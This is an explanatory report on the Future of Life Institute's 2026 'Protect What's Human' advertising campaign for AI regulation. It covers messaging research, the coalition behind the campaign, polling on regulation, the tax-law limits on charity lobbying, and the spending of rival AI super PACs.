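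Aguirre calls it the "bare minimum" that chatbots pass an independent safety test before release, but no US legislature appears to have required this. Nor do any seem to have adopted criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophes, or required independent review before development begins. The prohibition on superintelligence is the furthest from becoming law, and FLI left it out of its three state bills. A state that banned it alone could do little to stop a developer from moving the work elsewhere.

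## Why do the ads speak of children and work rather than human extinction?

FLI became known for warning of catastrophe, and on its website it still demands an end to the development of superhuman AI. The quoted narration of "Hands" and "Wisdom" includes neither the warning nor the demand. FLI doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it built the ads around craft and childhood. It most likely did so because years of warnings about extinction had made headlines but led few people to act.

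### Which warnings move people to act?

The most relevant research comes from the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) draws on Seismic's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. But many worried about its effect on things they already cared about, including relationships (60%) and jobs (57%). Among parents, 69% worried about their children forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

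In October 2025 the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would get people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, which includes human extinction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and the least compelling of four messages picked at random. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly. Each message came up about 3,500 times, so the random draw should have made little difference to the ranking.

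Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, then existential risk. Scores for the messages about children also varied least, so their exact wording seemed to matter less.

Some reports have overstated this result. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* said Seismic found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* added that this was true "across every demographic", but respondents aged 18 to 24 put existential risk fourth out of six. The message test also measured what would make people act, and people can take a danger seriously without seeing anything they can do about it. In polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, about the same share as worry about jobs.

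Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. They concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to messages about AI. They offer more suggestive evidence from Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through FLI's 2023 pause letter and rose only in August 2025, after news coverage of the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot.

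The message test has limits too. Respondents were predicting their own behavior, and nobody checked whether they later signed anything. The method also ranks messages only against each other, so even the top-ranked message might persuade very few people. And with three messages per theme, one badly worded message can pull down its theme's average, as happened with mental health.

Nothing public shows that FLI used this research, but the ads fit it well. Seismic's respondents talked about respect and being replaceable at work, as well as pay, and "Hands" is largely about pride in work. "Wisdom" deals with friends, mentors and first dates. One difference is that Seismic's messages about jobs and children did better when they described a risk, whereas the narrator of "Hands" reassures viewers that tools never replaced anyone. People in the focus groups rarely saw the threat to their own jobs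 as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. "Wisdom" may therefore be the better recruiting ad, even though jobs scored highest in the test.

Warnings about extinction can attract an audience. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got 1.6 million views from one paid collaboration on YouTube. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, told video creators that strangers get curious when he says "I think we might all die." But watching a video takes much less effort than contacting a lawmaker. FLI also pays for online content about AI safety and had funded 30 such projects by April 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. For the ads, it may have wanted a gentler message to reach people who hadn't gone looking for the subject.

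That month someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly written online about existential risk. An OpenAI executive blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". The attack came two months after the ads began, so it can't explain FLI's choice, but it gave the group another reason to keep its television advertising mild. Transformer argued against blaming the message, since climate activists have talked about existential stakes for decades without comparable violence.

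### Megan Garcia

Garcia gave the campaign a real family to talk about. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. He had been talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users chat with invented characters. That October she sued the company and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders.

Combs reported that Garcia and the companies had settled out of court. They announced the agreement in January 2026, a month before the ads started, but did not publish the terms. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the app had contributed to Setzer's death, and no appeals court decided whether a chatbot counts as a product. A family bringing a similar case in another state would have to argue much of it again, which is a fairly good argument for FLI's product liability bill.

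By the time of the launch, Garcia had testified before Congress and met Pope Leo XIV. In the campaign announcement, Hardin quoted her saying that AI had entered children's lives "often without parents even realizing it" and that people must put it "back under human control before it's too late". Garcia was talking about parents and lawmakers setting limits on a company, but the last phrase would fit just as well in a warning about superintelligence, since FLI's larger fear is of a machine that its own developers can't stop.

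Stories like hers can also mislead, as Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge. People judge how common something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, so coverage of a child's death may lead them to overestimate how often chatbots contribute to suicide. Garcia's case still shows that a company could offer such an app to a 14-year-old without any outside safety check, which is FLI's main complaint about consumer chatbots.

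### "Pro-human" as a coalition strategy

Aguirre called the campaign "pro-human" at its launch and accused Silicon Valley of building technology "not to help us, but to replace us". People can support this message for different reasons, without believing that superintelligence is coming. An evangelical pastor can take it to mean that people have a worth no machine shares, and a union organizer can take it as a defense of workers against employers who would automate their jobs. For progressives it can mean taking power away from a few rich companies.

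These groups already wanted a say in AI policy. In November 2025 Michael Toscano, of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, said that Trump needed to hear from religious Americans, workers and the child-safety movement, according to Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Two months later many of the same groups helped FLI finalize its Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its backers included Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals and Mike Kubzansky of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that on no other issue were Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing".

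The allies agree that AI companies need stricter rules, but they would probably disagree about which rules should come first. A coalition this broad is most useful for something like a child-safety bill, because a Republican legislator can support it without appearing to side with Sanders. The coalition is less dependable on superintelligence, because its members signed a document calling for a ban but many of them joined for other reasons. If Congress ever considered a ban, FLI might have to do most of the campaigning.

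Still, human control of AI seems popular. In polling reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI*, 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, compared with 77% for a principle against exploiting children. Respondents could agree without giving anything up, so this doesn't contradict Seismic's results. But it suggests FLI could have talked about control on television without mentioning extinction.

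### Do the ads hide FLI's larger aim?

A parent who signs up because of "Wisdom" may not realize that FLI wants to stop companies from building superintelligence. FLI argues that the ad's concerns and the dangers of superintelligence are part of the same problem. On its *Protect what's human* page, FLI accuses companies of racing to build "uncontrollable AI systems designed to replace humans". If AI could do everything a person can, companies could use it to replace employees, then managers, and eventually the people who make the important decisions. Humans might lose control that way even if no machine rebelled.

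This is reasonably convincing about work but less so about companion chatbots, since Character.AI could at any time have shut down the one Setzer used. A chatbot can harm a child without being powerful, and a dangerous research model might never talk to a child.

FLI is also open about what it wants. It promotes Aguirre's call to "close the gates on AGI and superintelligence" on its website, and its home page lists the ads next to a project on superintelligent agents. Most television viewers will never see those pages, so this only partly answers the objection. But it would be unfair to call the ads a trick, because FLI does want rules for ordinary chatbots. FLI would mislead lawmakers, however, if it told them that everyone who signed up out of concern for children had endorsed a ban on superintelligence.

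A more serious problem is that FLI could get chatbots regulated and still make little progress on its larger aim. A law that kept minors off companion apps would do almost nothing about a company that lost control of a model inside its own data center, perhaps months before releasing it. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that campaigns like this could achieve only age restrictions or parental controls, which might calm the public without giving regulators any new abilities. They hope that anger about specific harms will instead lead to mandatory testing, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection, which governments could later apply to more dangerous systems. As a precedent, though not a prediction, they cite environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy grew into a lasting political agenda.

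FLI's child-safety bill is better than an age limit in this respect, because it would create independent evaluators. But evaluators who are good at simulating a troubled teenager's conversations may not be good at finding out whether a model is deceiving its developers. The bill also wouldn't cover a model that a company used only internally.

In June 2026 the Internet Governance Project, a Georgia Tech research group skeptical of AI risk, argued that most "doomers" had retreated from predicting extinction to predicting the end of all human jobs, even though US unemployment was still only 4.3%. By that argument, FLI has replaced one failed warning with another.

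FLI hasn't retreated, though. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence less than four months before the ads began and repeated the demand a month after. Humanity's survival for three years also doesn't refute a warning about systems that nobody had yet built. The skeptics have a better case on jobs, because Aguirre said at the launch that AI "is already erasing human jobs". That could be true of some occupations while total employment holds up, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite early research suggesting that AI is affecting entry-level work. But a low unemployment rate is good evidence that AI had not replaced workers on a mass scale by mid-2026. If that doesn't happen soon, FLI will be easier to criticize, because Aguirre spoke of having only "a year or two" to act.

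### The dispute among safety advocates

People who share FLI's fear of superintelligence disagree about whether to seek a mass following. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer in spring 2026 that he was wary of building a popular movement. He thinks safety advocates' main strengths are their expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose them both. He also fears that if a movement took on enough demands to please everybody, extinction would drop off the list.

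Alex McCoy, who works on the left-wing side of the coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, replied that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that organized groups will shape what it passes. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, cares most about extinction but thinks advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination", including campaigns about children and data centers. McCoy is probably right that AI will be a political issue even if advocates stay out of politics, but that doesn't resolve Leicht's worry about what ends up in the bills.

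A larger argument broke out that autumn, though mainly about what AI companies should do. On 31 October, in *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) attacked a strategy he named SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He still favors a global pause, but if none comes, he wants the companies most serious about safety to be ahead, so that they can use their lead to make their systems safe before less careful rivals catch up. He thinks that telling those companies to stop alone, and their employees to quit, would sacrifice this backup plan for little or no gain. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, summarized the choice as getting developers to stop or keeping the most responsible ones ahead.

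Several people objected within days. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argued that people building something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop, and that moderate pressure to stop could also help the backup plan. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defended the idea of a company pausing training on its own and resuming if nobody followed. This resembles the assurance contract Aguirre proposed in January, except that the company in Irving's proposal would stop before anyone else had agreed to.

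Vitalik Buterin, FLI's largest donor, joined the debate on 28 November with *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He wrote that Alexander's backup plan and openly nationalistic calls to win the race "amount to basically the exact same thing", because in both a group that trusts itself rushes to build dangerous technology first. He blamed a shift among Bay Area thinkers from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" politics. His preference for large coalitions fits FLI's campaign well.

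None of this was a judgment of the ads, and Alexander himself accepts that public awareness helps the case for a global pause. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, came closest to addressing the question FLI faced. She argued that involving the public is "not very dangerous" and that badly designed regulation will very often just slow AI down by accident, which she considers a small problem compared with regulating too little. That is a good answer to people who fear that voters will demand too much, but it doesn't address Leicht's fear that they will settle for laws on children and data centers that leave the most dangerous research alone.

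## Do Americans want AI regulated, as the campaign says?

At the launch of Protect What's Human, Hardin said that regulating AI had "massive bipartisan support" outside Washington and the San Francisco Bay Area, including from Trump's voters. Hardin also said that a "large majority" of people in the five campaign states expressed "strong support" for regulation. Hardin cited no poll for either claim, and FLI's own survey can't have been the source because it began ten days later.

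The campaign is right that most Americans, including most Republicans, want more AI regulation than there is now. But support among Republicans and support for letting states write the rules are both weaker than FLI suggests, and few voters treat AI as a top issue.

### FLI's own survey

FLI surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026. For each of six pairs of opposing statements, respondents chose the one they agreed with more. In the broadest pair, one statement began "AI should serve people, not replace them" and the other began "AI progress should move fast". The first got 80% and the second 10%, with 10% unsure. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) breaks down the results by party only for this pair, where 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters chose the first statement. FLI says that Trump voters also favored oversight and accountability by large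 margins on the other questions, but doesn't give the figures.

The 80% is less impressive when the two statements are read in full in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026). The first also includes promises to protect children, families and privacy, and to hold companies accountable. A voter who cares about any one of these has a reason to choose it. The second offers "freedom to build and deploy powerful systems", which benefits developers more obviously than voters. None of the six pairs mentions two of the main arguments against state regulation, competition with China and the burden of complying with fifty sets of state laws.

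The figures FLI publicized most, 83% and 77%, come from a later part of the survey, where respondents agreed or disagreed with the Declaration's principles one at a time. The most popular principle, at 85%, was that humans should be able to understand, guide, limit and override AI. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) wrongly ranks human control of AI first, at 83%, and protecting children from exploitation second, at 77%. At least five principles scored higher than the one on children.

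The gap between 83% and 77% may not mean much. One respondent in ten disagreed that companies "must not be allowed to exploit children". Few voters are likely to favor exploiting children, so some respondents had probably misread the sentence or stopped paying attention. In the first group of principles, on human control, no more than 4% strongly disagreed with any principle. For the later principles on children, liberty and liability, the figure was usually 6% to 10%. If respondents saw the principles in the published order, fatigue could explain much of the difference.

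Two results directly concern FLI's demands. Testing chatbots "like drugs" before release had 74% support. The Declaration's conditional ban on superintelligence had 69% support, with 9% opposed and about a quarter unsure.

### What the margin of error leaves out

For a random sample of n people who split evenly on a question, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/n), or about 3 points for 1,004 people. If FLI repeated the survey many times with new random samples, about 95% of the results would fall within 3 points of what it would get by asking every likely voter.

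FLI gives a larger margin of error, 4.7 points, probably because it weighted some respondents more heavily than others. It did this to make the sample resemble the electorate, and also adjusted for how well people did on attention checks. Unequal weights make a sample less informative, and 4.7 points is the margin for a random sample of about 435 people. For Trump voters alone, roughly half the sample, the margin would be between 6 and 7 points, so their 73% is still a clear majority.

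Both calculations cover only the chance involved in who ends up in the sample. They don't account for possible differences between people who join online survey panels and people who don't, or for wording that steers people toward one answer. If FLI had asked a million people to choose between the same two statements, the margin of error would have shrunk to a tenth of a point, but any bias in the wording would have remained.

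### Do Trump's voters agree?

The most detailed evidence on Trump voters comes from the Institute for Family Studies, which later signed FLI's Declaration. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 voters, with large samples in Kentucky, Michigan and four other states. The survey took place in December 2025, two months before the ads (Toscano and Bailey, *Utah Poll*).

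About 80% of respondents nationally wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, and voters in both parties strongly supported regulating the companies. When Toscano and Stone asked which harms should bring major fines, 70% supported them for a chatbot that persuades a depressed teenager to commit suicide, but only 43% for one that gives a student wrong answers. This gap suggests that respondents weren't simply agreeing with everything.

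In an experiment included in the survey, each respondent heard about one candidate, either a Democrat or a Republican, who wanted to make AI companies liable for harm to children, limit state AI laws, or speed up permits for power plants that supply data centers. Respondents then said whether the candidate's position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Trump voters said they were more likely to vote for Republicans who supported liability. In the 17 states where Trump did best, they said they were less likely to vote for Republicans who wanted to limit state AI laws.

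The Future of Life Institute told its newsletter subscribers that accelerating AI was "a political loser for Republicans, especially in red states". Toscano and Stone's results are more mixed. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about candidates who would limit state laws, and Republicans in blue states favored such candidates. The blue-state result also contradicts their own statement that "there are absolutely no pro-AI positions that are winners".

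Toscano and Stone give no margin of error. The margin for a random sample of 6,200 would be just over 1 point, but the experiment split respondents six ways. The finding about red-state Trump voters and limits on state laws probably rests on a few hundred people, so its margin is likely 5 points or more. Because respondents were assigned at random, the experiment shows that a candidate's position changed their answers, but it can't show how they would vote after months of hearing about prices and immigration. Toscano and Stone advise taking such answers "with a grain of salt".

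### The five states

No single public poll seems to cover all five campaign states. The closest match is a survey of eight states with competitive Senate races, including every campaign state except Kentucky. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI oversight, finished it the day before the launch. Its *New Polling* (2026) reports that 81% of respondents across the eight states preferred "regulatory guardrails" and 6% preferred no regulation. Nothing public shows that FLI relied on this survey.

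The AI Policy Institute's *Generic Crosstabs* (2026) breaks many of the answers down by state:

| Share of likely voters who agree or support | Iowa | Maine | Michigan | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch | 87% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| Nobody should build AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it | 85% | 80% | 83% | 80% |
| AI companies must have strong cybersecurity | 67% | 71% | 70% | 69% |
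| States may regulate AI even if Washington does too | 42% | 49% | 50% | 45% |
| Congress should put the federal center that tests AI on a permanent footing | 44% | 51% | 47% | 48% |

Large majorities of Americans agree with broad principles, but support is much lower for some of the decisions lawmakers face. Opponents are still a minority in every row of the table because many people are unsure.

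Researchers at the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found more support for specific rules. In their *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 80% of 2,000 Iowans wanted a government-designed test for new AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. Republicans (81%) and Democrats (82%) barely differed. Their *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports at least 71% support for the test in every state and district surveyed, including Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The researchers didn't ask about testing chatbots, so the test doesn't quite match FLI's proposal.

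The best evidence for Kentucky is Toscano and Stone's survey of six states. They found that support for regulation in those states was about as high as it was nationally, or higher, though Kentuckians were perhaps slightly less hostile to AI than other voters.

FLI's claim therefore holds if it means that large majorities in the five states support some regulation. "Strong support" is harder to defend, because the state surveys mostly recorded which side people were on, not how strongly they felt.

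### How bipartisan is it?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a fairer question than FLI did. It asked adults whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. It used a probability-based panel, whose members are recruited by chance instead of volunteering. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65% said "too little" in February and March, and 8% said "too much".

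Among Democrats, 77% said the government had done "too little", compared with 53% of Republicans. The margin of error for Republicans is between 5 and 6 points, so those who said "too little" may not have been a majority of the party that spring. Another 38% of Republicans thought the government had done about the right amount. Support for more regulation is bipartisan, but "massive" describes support among Democrats much better than among Republicans.

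The parties disagree more clearly about preemption, which means letting federal law override state AI laws. In an AI Policy Institute poll, Republicans favored it by 45% to 36%, while Democrats preferred to let states regulate too, by 55% to 25%. Toscano and Stone found 62% of voters in favor of letting states regulate AI, but their question didn't include a federal law as the alternative.

This weakens FLI's claim that policymakers are at odds with their constituents. Although Congress has done less than most voters want, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the 2025 moratorium, and more Republican voters support than oppose the single national law that some Republican politicians want.

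Many Americans appear to want the federal government to regulate AI but doubt that it will do the job well. In the Maryland researchers' national survey, 80% of adults favored a new federal agency for AI. But Fox News reported in *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had hardly changed since 2023. Opponents of a particular bill could use that doubt to argue against it.

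### Why support can look larger than it is

One-sided wording has the most visible effect on poll results. In February, 77% of adults told the Maryland researchers they favored working with other countries on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI, as did 78% of Republicans. In May, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently. Only 51% chose coordination, and about six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone. The two polls differed in other ways too, but the large gap among Republicans is probably mostly because the Fox News question offered them an appealing alternative.

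Leaving out costs can have a similar effect. The Maryland researchers didn't tell Iowans what a government test might cost or how long it might delay a useful product. They had tried such proposals on earlier respondents who heard arguments for and against, so support probably wouldn't fall sharply under criticism. But the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) explains that they chose the questions because majorities of both parties had already supported the proposals. That makes the two parties look more united than they would on a random selection of bills.

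The AI Policy Institute did mention drawbacks in some questions. Support for cybersecurity rules was 70% among respondents told that the rules could be expensive and slow development. After hearing that giving the federal testing center a permanent legal basis might create unnecessary bureaucracy, 47% supported the idea, 17% opposed it, and 36% weren't sure. The arguments may not explain all of the drop in support, since few voters have heard of the center. Still, hearing both sides seems to leave many people undecided without turning them against regulation.

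People can also agree with a policy without caring much about it. Harbath reported in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters considered it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. But voters can call every issue important, so this figure doesn't show how they rank AI against other issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a poll that asked 3,008 registered voters to name their top two issues. Only 6% named AI, although 27% thought it was likely to cause human extinction. Seismic also found that people ranked AI below problems such as war and unemployment.

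The 6% may matter more to a politician than the 81%. A senator risks little by voting against an AI bill that most constituents favor if almost all of them vote on other issues. So FLI's best argument for advertising is that people already agree with it but don't yet act on that view, which is a more modest claim than "massive bipartisan support".

### Did opinion change during 2026?

The Annenberg researchers repeated their question between 16 June and 19 July, mostly with the same people. The share saying that the government had done too little rose from 65% to 68%, which is within the margin of error. Among Republicans it rose from 53% to 58%. That change could also be due to chance, but 58% is a fairly clear majority. The share of all adults who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell from 42% to 39%, again within the margin of error.

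Opposition to building new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The quoted narration of FLI's ads doesn't mention data centers.

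## Who else was paying to influence AI policy, and what does the law allow each to do?

When FLI launched Protect What's Human, Hardin complained that "Big Tech anti-regulation PACs" were spending heavily to elect candidates picked by Silicon Valley. FLI is a charity, so it couldn't respond by backing candidates of its own. Super PACs could, and by the November 2026 elections those focused on AI had spent about ten times the maximum budget of FLI's campaign. Much of that money came from supporters of more regulation.

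### What may each kind of group do?

A 501(c)(3) charity gets the most generous tax treatment and faces the tightest limits. Its donors can deduct their gifts, but it must stay out of elections. The IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* calls the ban absolute and applies it to public statements as well as money. FLI would break it just by announcing which candidate it preferred for Maine's Senate seat. A charity may lobby for laws, within limits.

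A 501(c)(4) advocacy group may lobby without limit. It may also campaign for candidates as long as that isn't its primary activity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal* (2024), although it can owe tax on some of that spending. Its donors get no tax deduction, but the public usually doesn't learn who they are.

Super PACs exist to win elections. The Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* explains that they can take unlimited contributions from individuals, companies and unions, and can spend without limit if they act independently of candidates and parties. They must report their donors, but the Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that this doesn't always reveal the original source of the money. If an advocacy group gives a super PAC $5 million, the public record may show only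 the group's name.

A political network can therefore do more by having both an advocacy group to pay for ads about bills and a super PAC to pay for ads about candidates. The two main AI networks in 2026 each had both.

### Is "regulate AI" lobbying?

A charity's message to the public counts as grassroots lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation, takes a view on it and encourages people to act on it. This test comes from a federal regulation in the eCFR, *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*. A charity can encourage action by telling people to contact a legislator, printing a legislator's phone number, supplying a petition, or saying that a legislator who will vote on the bill opposes the charity's view or is undecided. According to the IRS, specific legislation includes proposals that haven't been introduced yet if the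 charity supports or opposes them.

Two examples in the regulation come close to FLI's case. In one, a pamphlet asks readers to send their legislators a coupon reading "I support a drug-free America." The pamphlet isn't grassroots lobbying, even though it tells people to contact lawmakers, because many drug bills are pending and the slogan doesn't identify any of them. In the other, a pamphlet tells readers to ask their senators to vote for the "President's plan for a drug-free America." That is grassroots lobbying, because people widely use the phrase for one specific bill.

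"Regulate AI" is much more like the coupon. Many AI bills were pending when the ads began, and nobody used the phrase to refer to a particular one, so the narration that FLI and reporters quoted fails the first part of the test. FLI has had specific proposals to promote since it published its model bills in July 2026. An ad telling viewers to ask their state senator to pass the Safe AI for Kids Act would meet all three parts.

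A stricter rule covers mass-media ads that run shortly before a vote. The law may presume that a paid ad is grassroots lobbying if it runs in the two weeks before a legislature or full committee votes on a highly publicized bill, takes a view on the bill's general subject, and either refers to the bill or encourages the public to contact legislators about the subject. The charity can rebut the presumption by showing that the timing was unrelated to the vote, or that it regularly runs such ads regardless of what the legislature is doing.

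"Hands" and "Wisdom" don't appear to do either of those things, but adding a line like "Tell your legislators to regulate AI" would have made them risky. An ad with that line could run one week without counting as lobbying, then count the next week because a committee had scheduled a vote on a bill with heavy local news coverage. It might also count on television but not on a streaming service, because the rule defines mass media as television, radio, billboards, and general newspapers and magazines.

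### How much may a charity spend?

Charities can choose between two ways of measuring their lobbying. One, under section 501(h) of the tax code, sets fixed spending limits that rise with a charity's budget. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the maximum as $1 million a year, which a charity reaches once it spends $17 million on its mission. FLI spent far more than $17 million in 2025. No more than a quarter of the limit can go to grassroots lobbying, which means a maximum of $250,000 a year, as PolicyRisk notes. A charity that goes over these limits owes a 25% tax on the excess.

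Suppose FLI had made the election, spent the full $8 million and named a bill, so that all of it counted as grassroots lobbying. FLI would have exceeded the limit by $7.75 million and owed about $1.9 million in tax. It would probably also have lost its tax exemption, which a charity loses if its lobbying averages more than 150% of its limits over four years. For grassroots lobbying, the most it could spend over the four years is $1.5 million. Even $1.6 million, the smallest total consistent with FLI's public statements, would have exceeded that.

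This is probably a major reason the ads are so vague about what viewers should do. The ban on taking part in elections may also explain why the quoted narration doesn't mention politicians. If an ad accused a senator of ignoring voters on AI and ran in that senator's state in an election year, it could easily look like an attempt to defeat the senator.

FLI's "action alerts" are a sensible way around the problem. An email asking people to call a legislator about a named bill is clearly grassroots lobbying, but emails are cheap, so FLI could send many without spending $250,000. Sending them wouldn't turn the earlier television ads into lobbying. Older material can become lobbying under the regulation when a charity later uses it with a direct call to act, but only if the material already referred to specific legislation.

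All this assumes that FLI paid for the ads and that it made the 501(h) election. It probably did pay, because it announced the campaign as its own and named no other funder. A television station's records in the FCC's *Political Files* show that FLI also bought airtime under its own name in 2024. But another organization could have shared the cost. FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 list seven other nonprofits with Aguirre on their boards, including Future of Life Action and Research, although nothing public connects that group to the ads. If an advocacy group paid for some of them, the charity limits wouldn't apply to its share.

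It is less clear whether FLI made the election. Its 2024 tax return, as reproduced by Siviq, lists $277,827 in lobbying fees, well within the overall limit. A charity that hasn't made the election must not let lobbying become a "substantial part" of its activities. The IRS considers all the circumstances, including staff and volunteer time as well as money, and a charity can lose its exemption for a single year of excessive lobbying. The three-part test was written for charities that have made the election, so one that hasn't would be less certain that a slogan like "regulate AI" didn't count as lobbying.

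### How much did the other groups have?

Published figures for AI political spending are hard to compare because they mix money that donors have promised with money that groups have received or spent. Some totals also include nonprofits, while others cover only super PACs.

| Group | Legal form | Promised or announced | Received | Known spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect What's Human | Charity campaign | Up to $8 million | Unclear | Between $1.6 million and $8 million |
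| Leading the Future | Super PAC network | Around $100 million at launch | Probably at least $75 million | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; about $10 million in the general election |
| Build American AI | Advocacy group | $10 million campaign | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta's committees | State political committees | About $65 million | Unclear | Unclear |
| Public First | Advocacy group and three PACs | Unclear | Over $80 million by its own account | About $15 million for Bores |
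| Guardrails Alliance | Advocacy group and super PAC | Unclear | $11.7 million | Unclear |

Leading the Future was the largest of these groups. It launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation under a single national law that overrides state ones. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors.

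Leading the Future had reportedly raised more than $100 million by June 2026, but that figure may have included pledges. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. If his first gift was the same size, the three largest donations total $75 million, and the withdrawn gift would have brought them to $100 million. The group had more than $31 million at the end of June and just over $20 million after the elections, which fits the roughly $10 million it spent on the general election.

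Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, ran the closest opposing counterpart to Protect What's Human, a $10 million advertising campaign for a national AI law announced in November 2025. The budget was similar to FLI's, but Build American AI's legal position was very different. As an advocacy group, it could name a bill, tell viewers to call their senators about it and keep the ads running until the day of the vote.

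Meta focused mostly on the states. By February 2026 it had reportedly set aside about $65 million for committees supporting state candidates friendly to the AI industry, starting in Texas and Illinois. Totals for congressional races exclude this money, so they understate what the industry spent. The money also matters more to FLI than the national coverage suggests, because FLI wrote its model bills for state legislatures.

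### Money on the side of regulation

Public First is the main rival of Leading the Future. It has an advocacy group, Public First Action, and three political committees, one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* reported that $20 million of the $80 million had arrived in ten days, which the organizers attributed to a backlash against industry spending. The $80 million is the group's own figure for money raised, so it isn't directly comparable to what Leading the Future spent.

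Slightly less than a quarter of the total came from Anthropic, which gave Public First Action $20 million early in 2026. The company appears to have given the same amount again in July, after that announcement. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that Anthropic barred the group from spending the company's money on elections. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, separately gave $1 million to the super PAC side.

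Despite Anthropic's condition, its money could have helped the network's candidates without paying for any ads about them, and nothing about this is improper. If the money pays for lobbying and issue ads, Public First Action can save other donors' money for elections. And because an advocacy group may campaign only if that isn't its primary activity, a larger budget for other work lets it campaign more.

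Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group backed by tech workers, had raised $11.7 million by October. It opposed some Democrats, and other Democrats warned that this could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI. Curi reported an analysis finding that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections. The analysis seems to mix money raised with money spent, because it lists Guardrails Alliance as a spender but gives only the amount the group had raised.

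Some of these donors were reacting to Leading the Future. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, gave to candidates in both parties because he didn't want a repeat of 2024, when crypto money strongly influenced most candidates' positions. He told Curi that he stepped in because a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" might frighten politicians into silence.

Hardin's picture of Silicon Valley money against everyday Americans was incomplete from early in the campaign, and more so by the autumn, because one of the largest AI companies was funding the side that favored regulation. FLI takes no money from AI companies, so it can fairly say that it wasn't part of this contest between developers. But a viewer who saw several ads for AI regulation in 2026 would have had trouble telling which ones an AI company had helped pay for.

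### The Alex Bores primary

The most expensive fight took place in New York's 12th congressional district, where Jerry Nadler was leaving the House. State assemblymember Alex Bores was one of the Democrats running to replace him. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's safety law for the most advanced AI models, and Leading the Future made him its top target.

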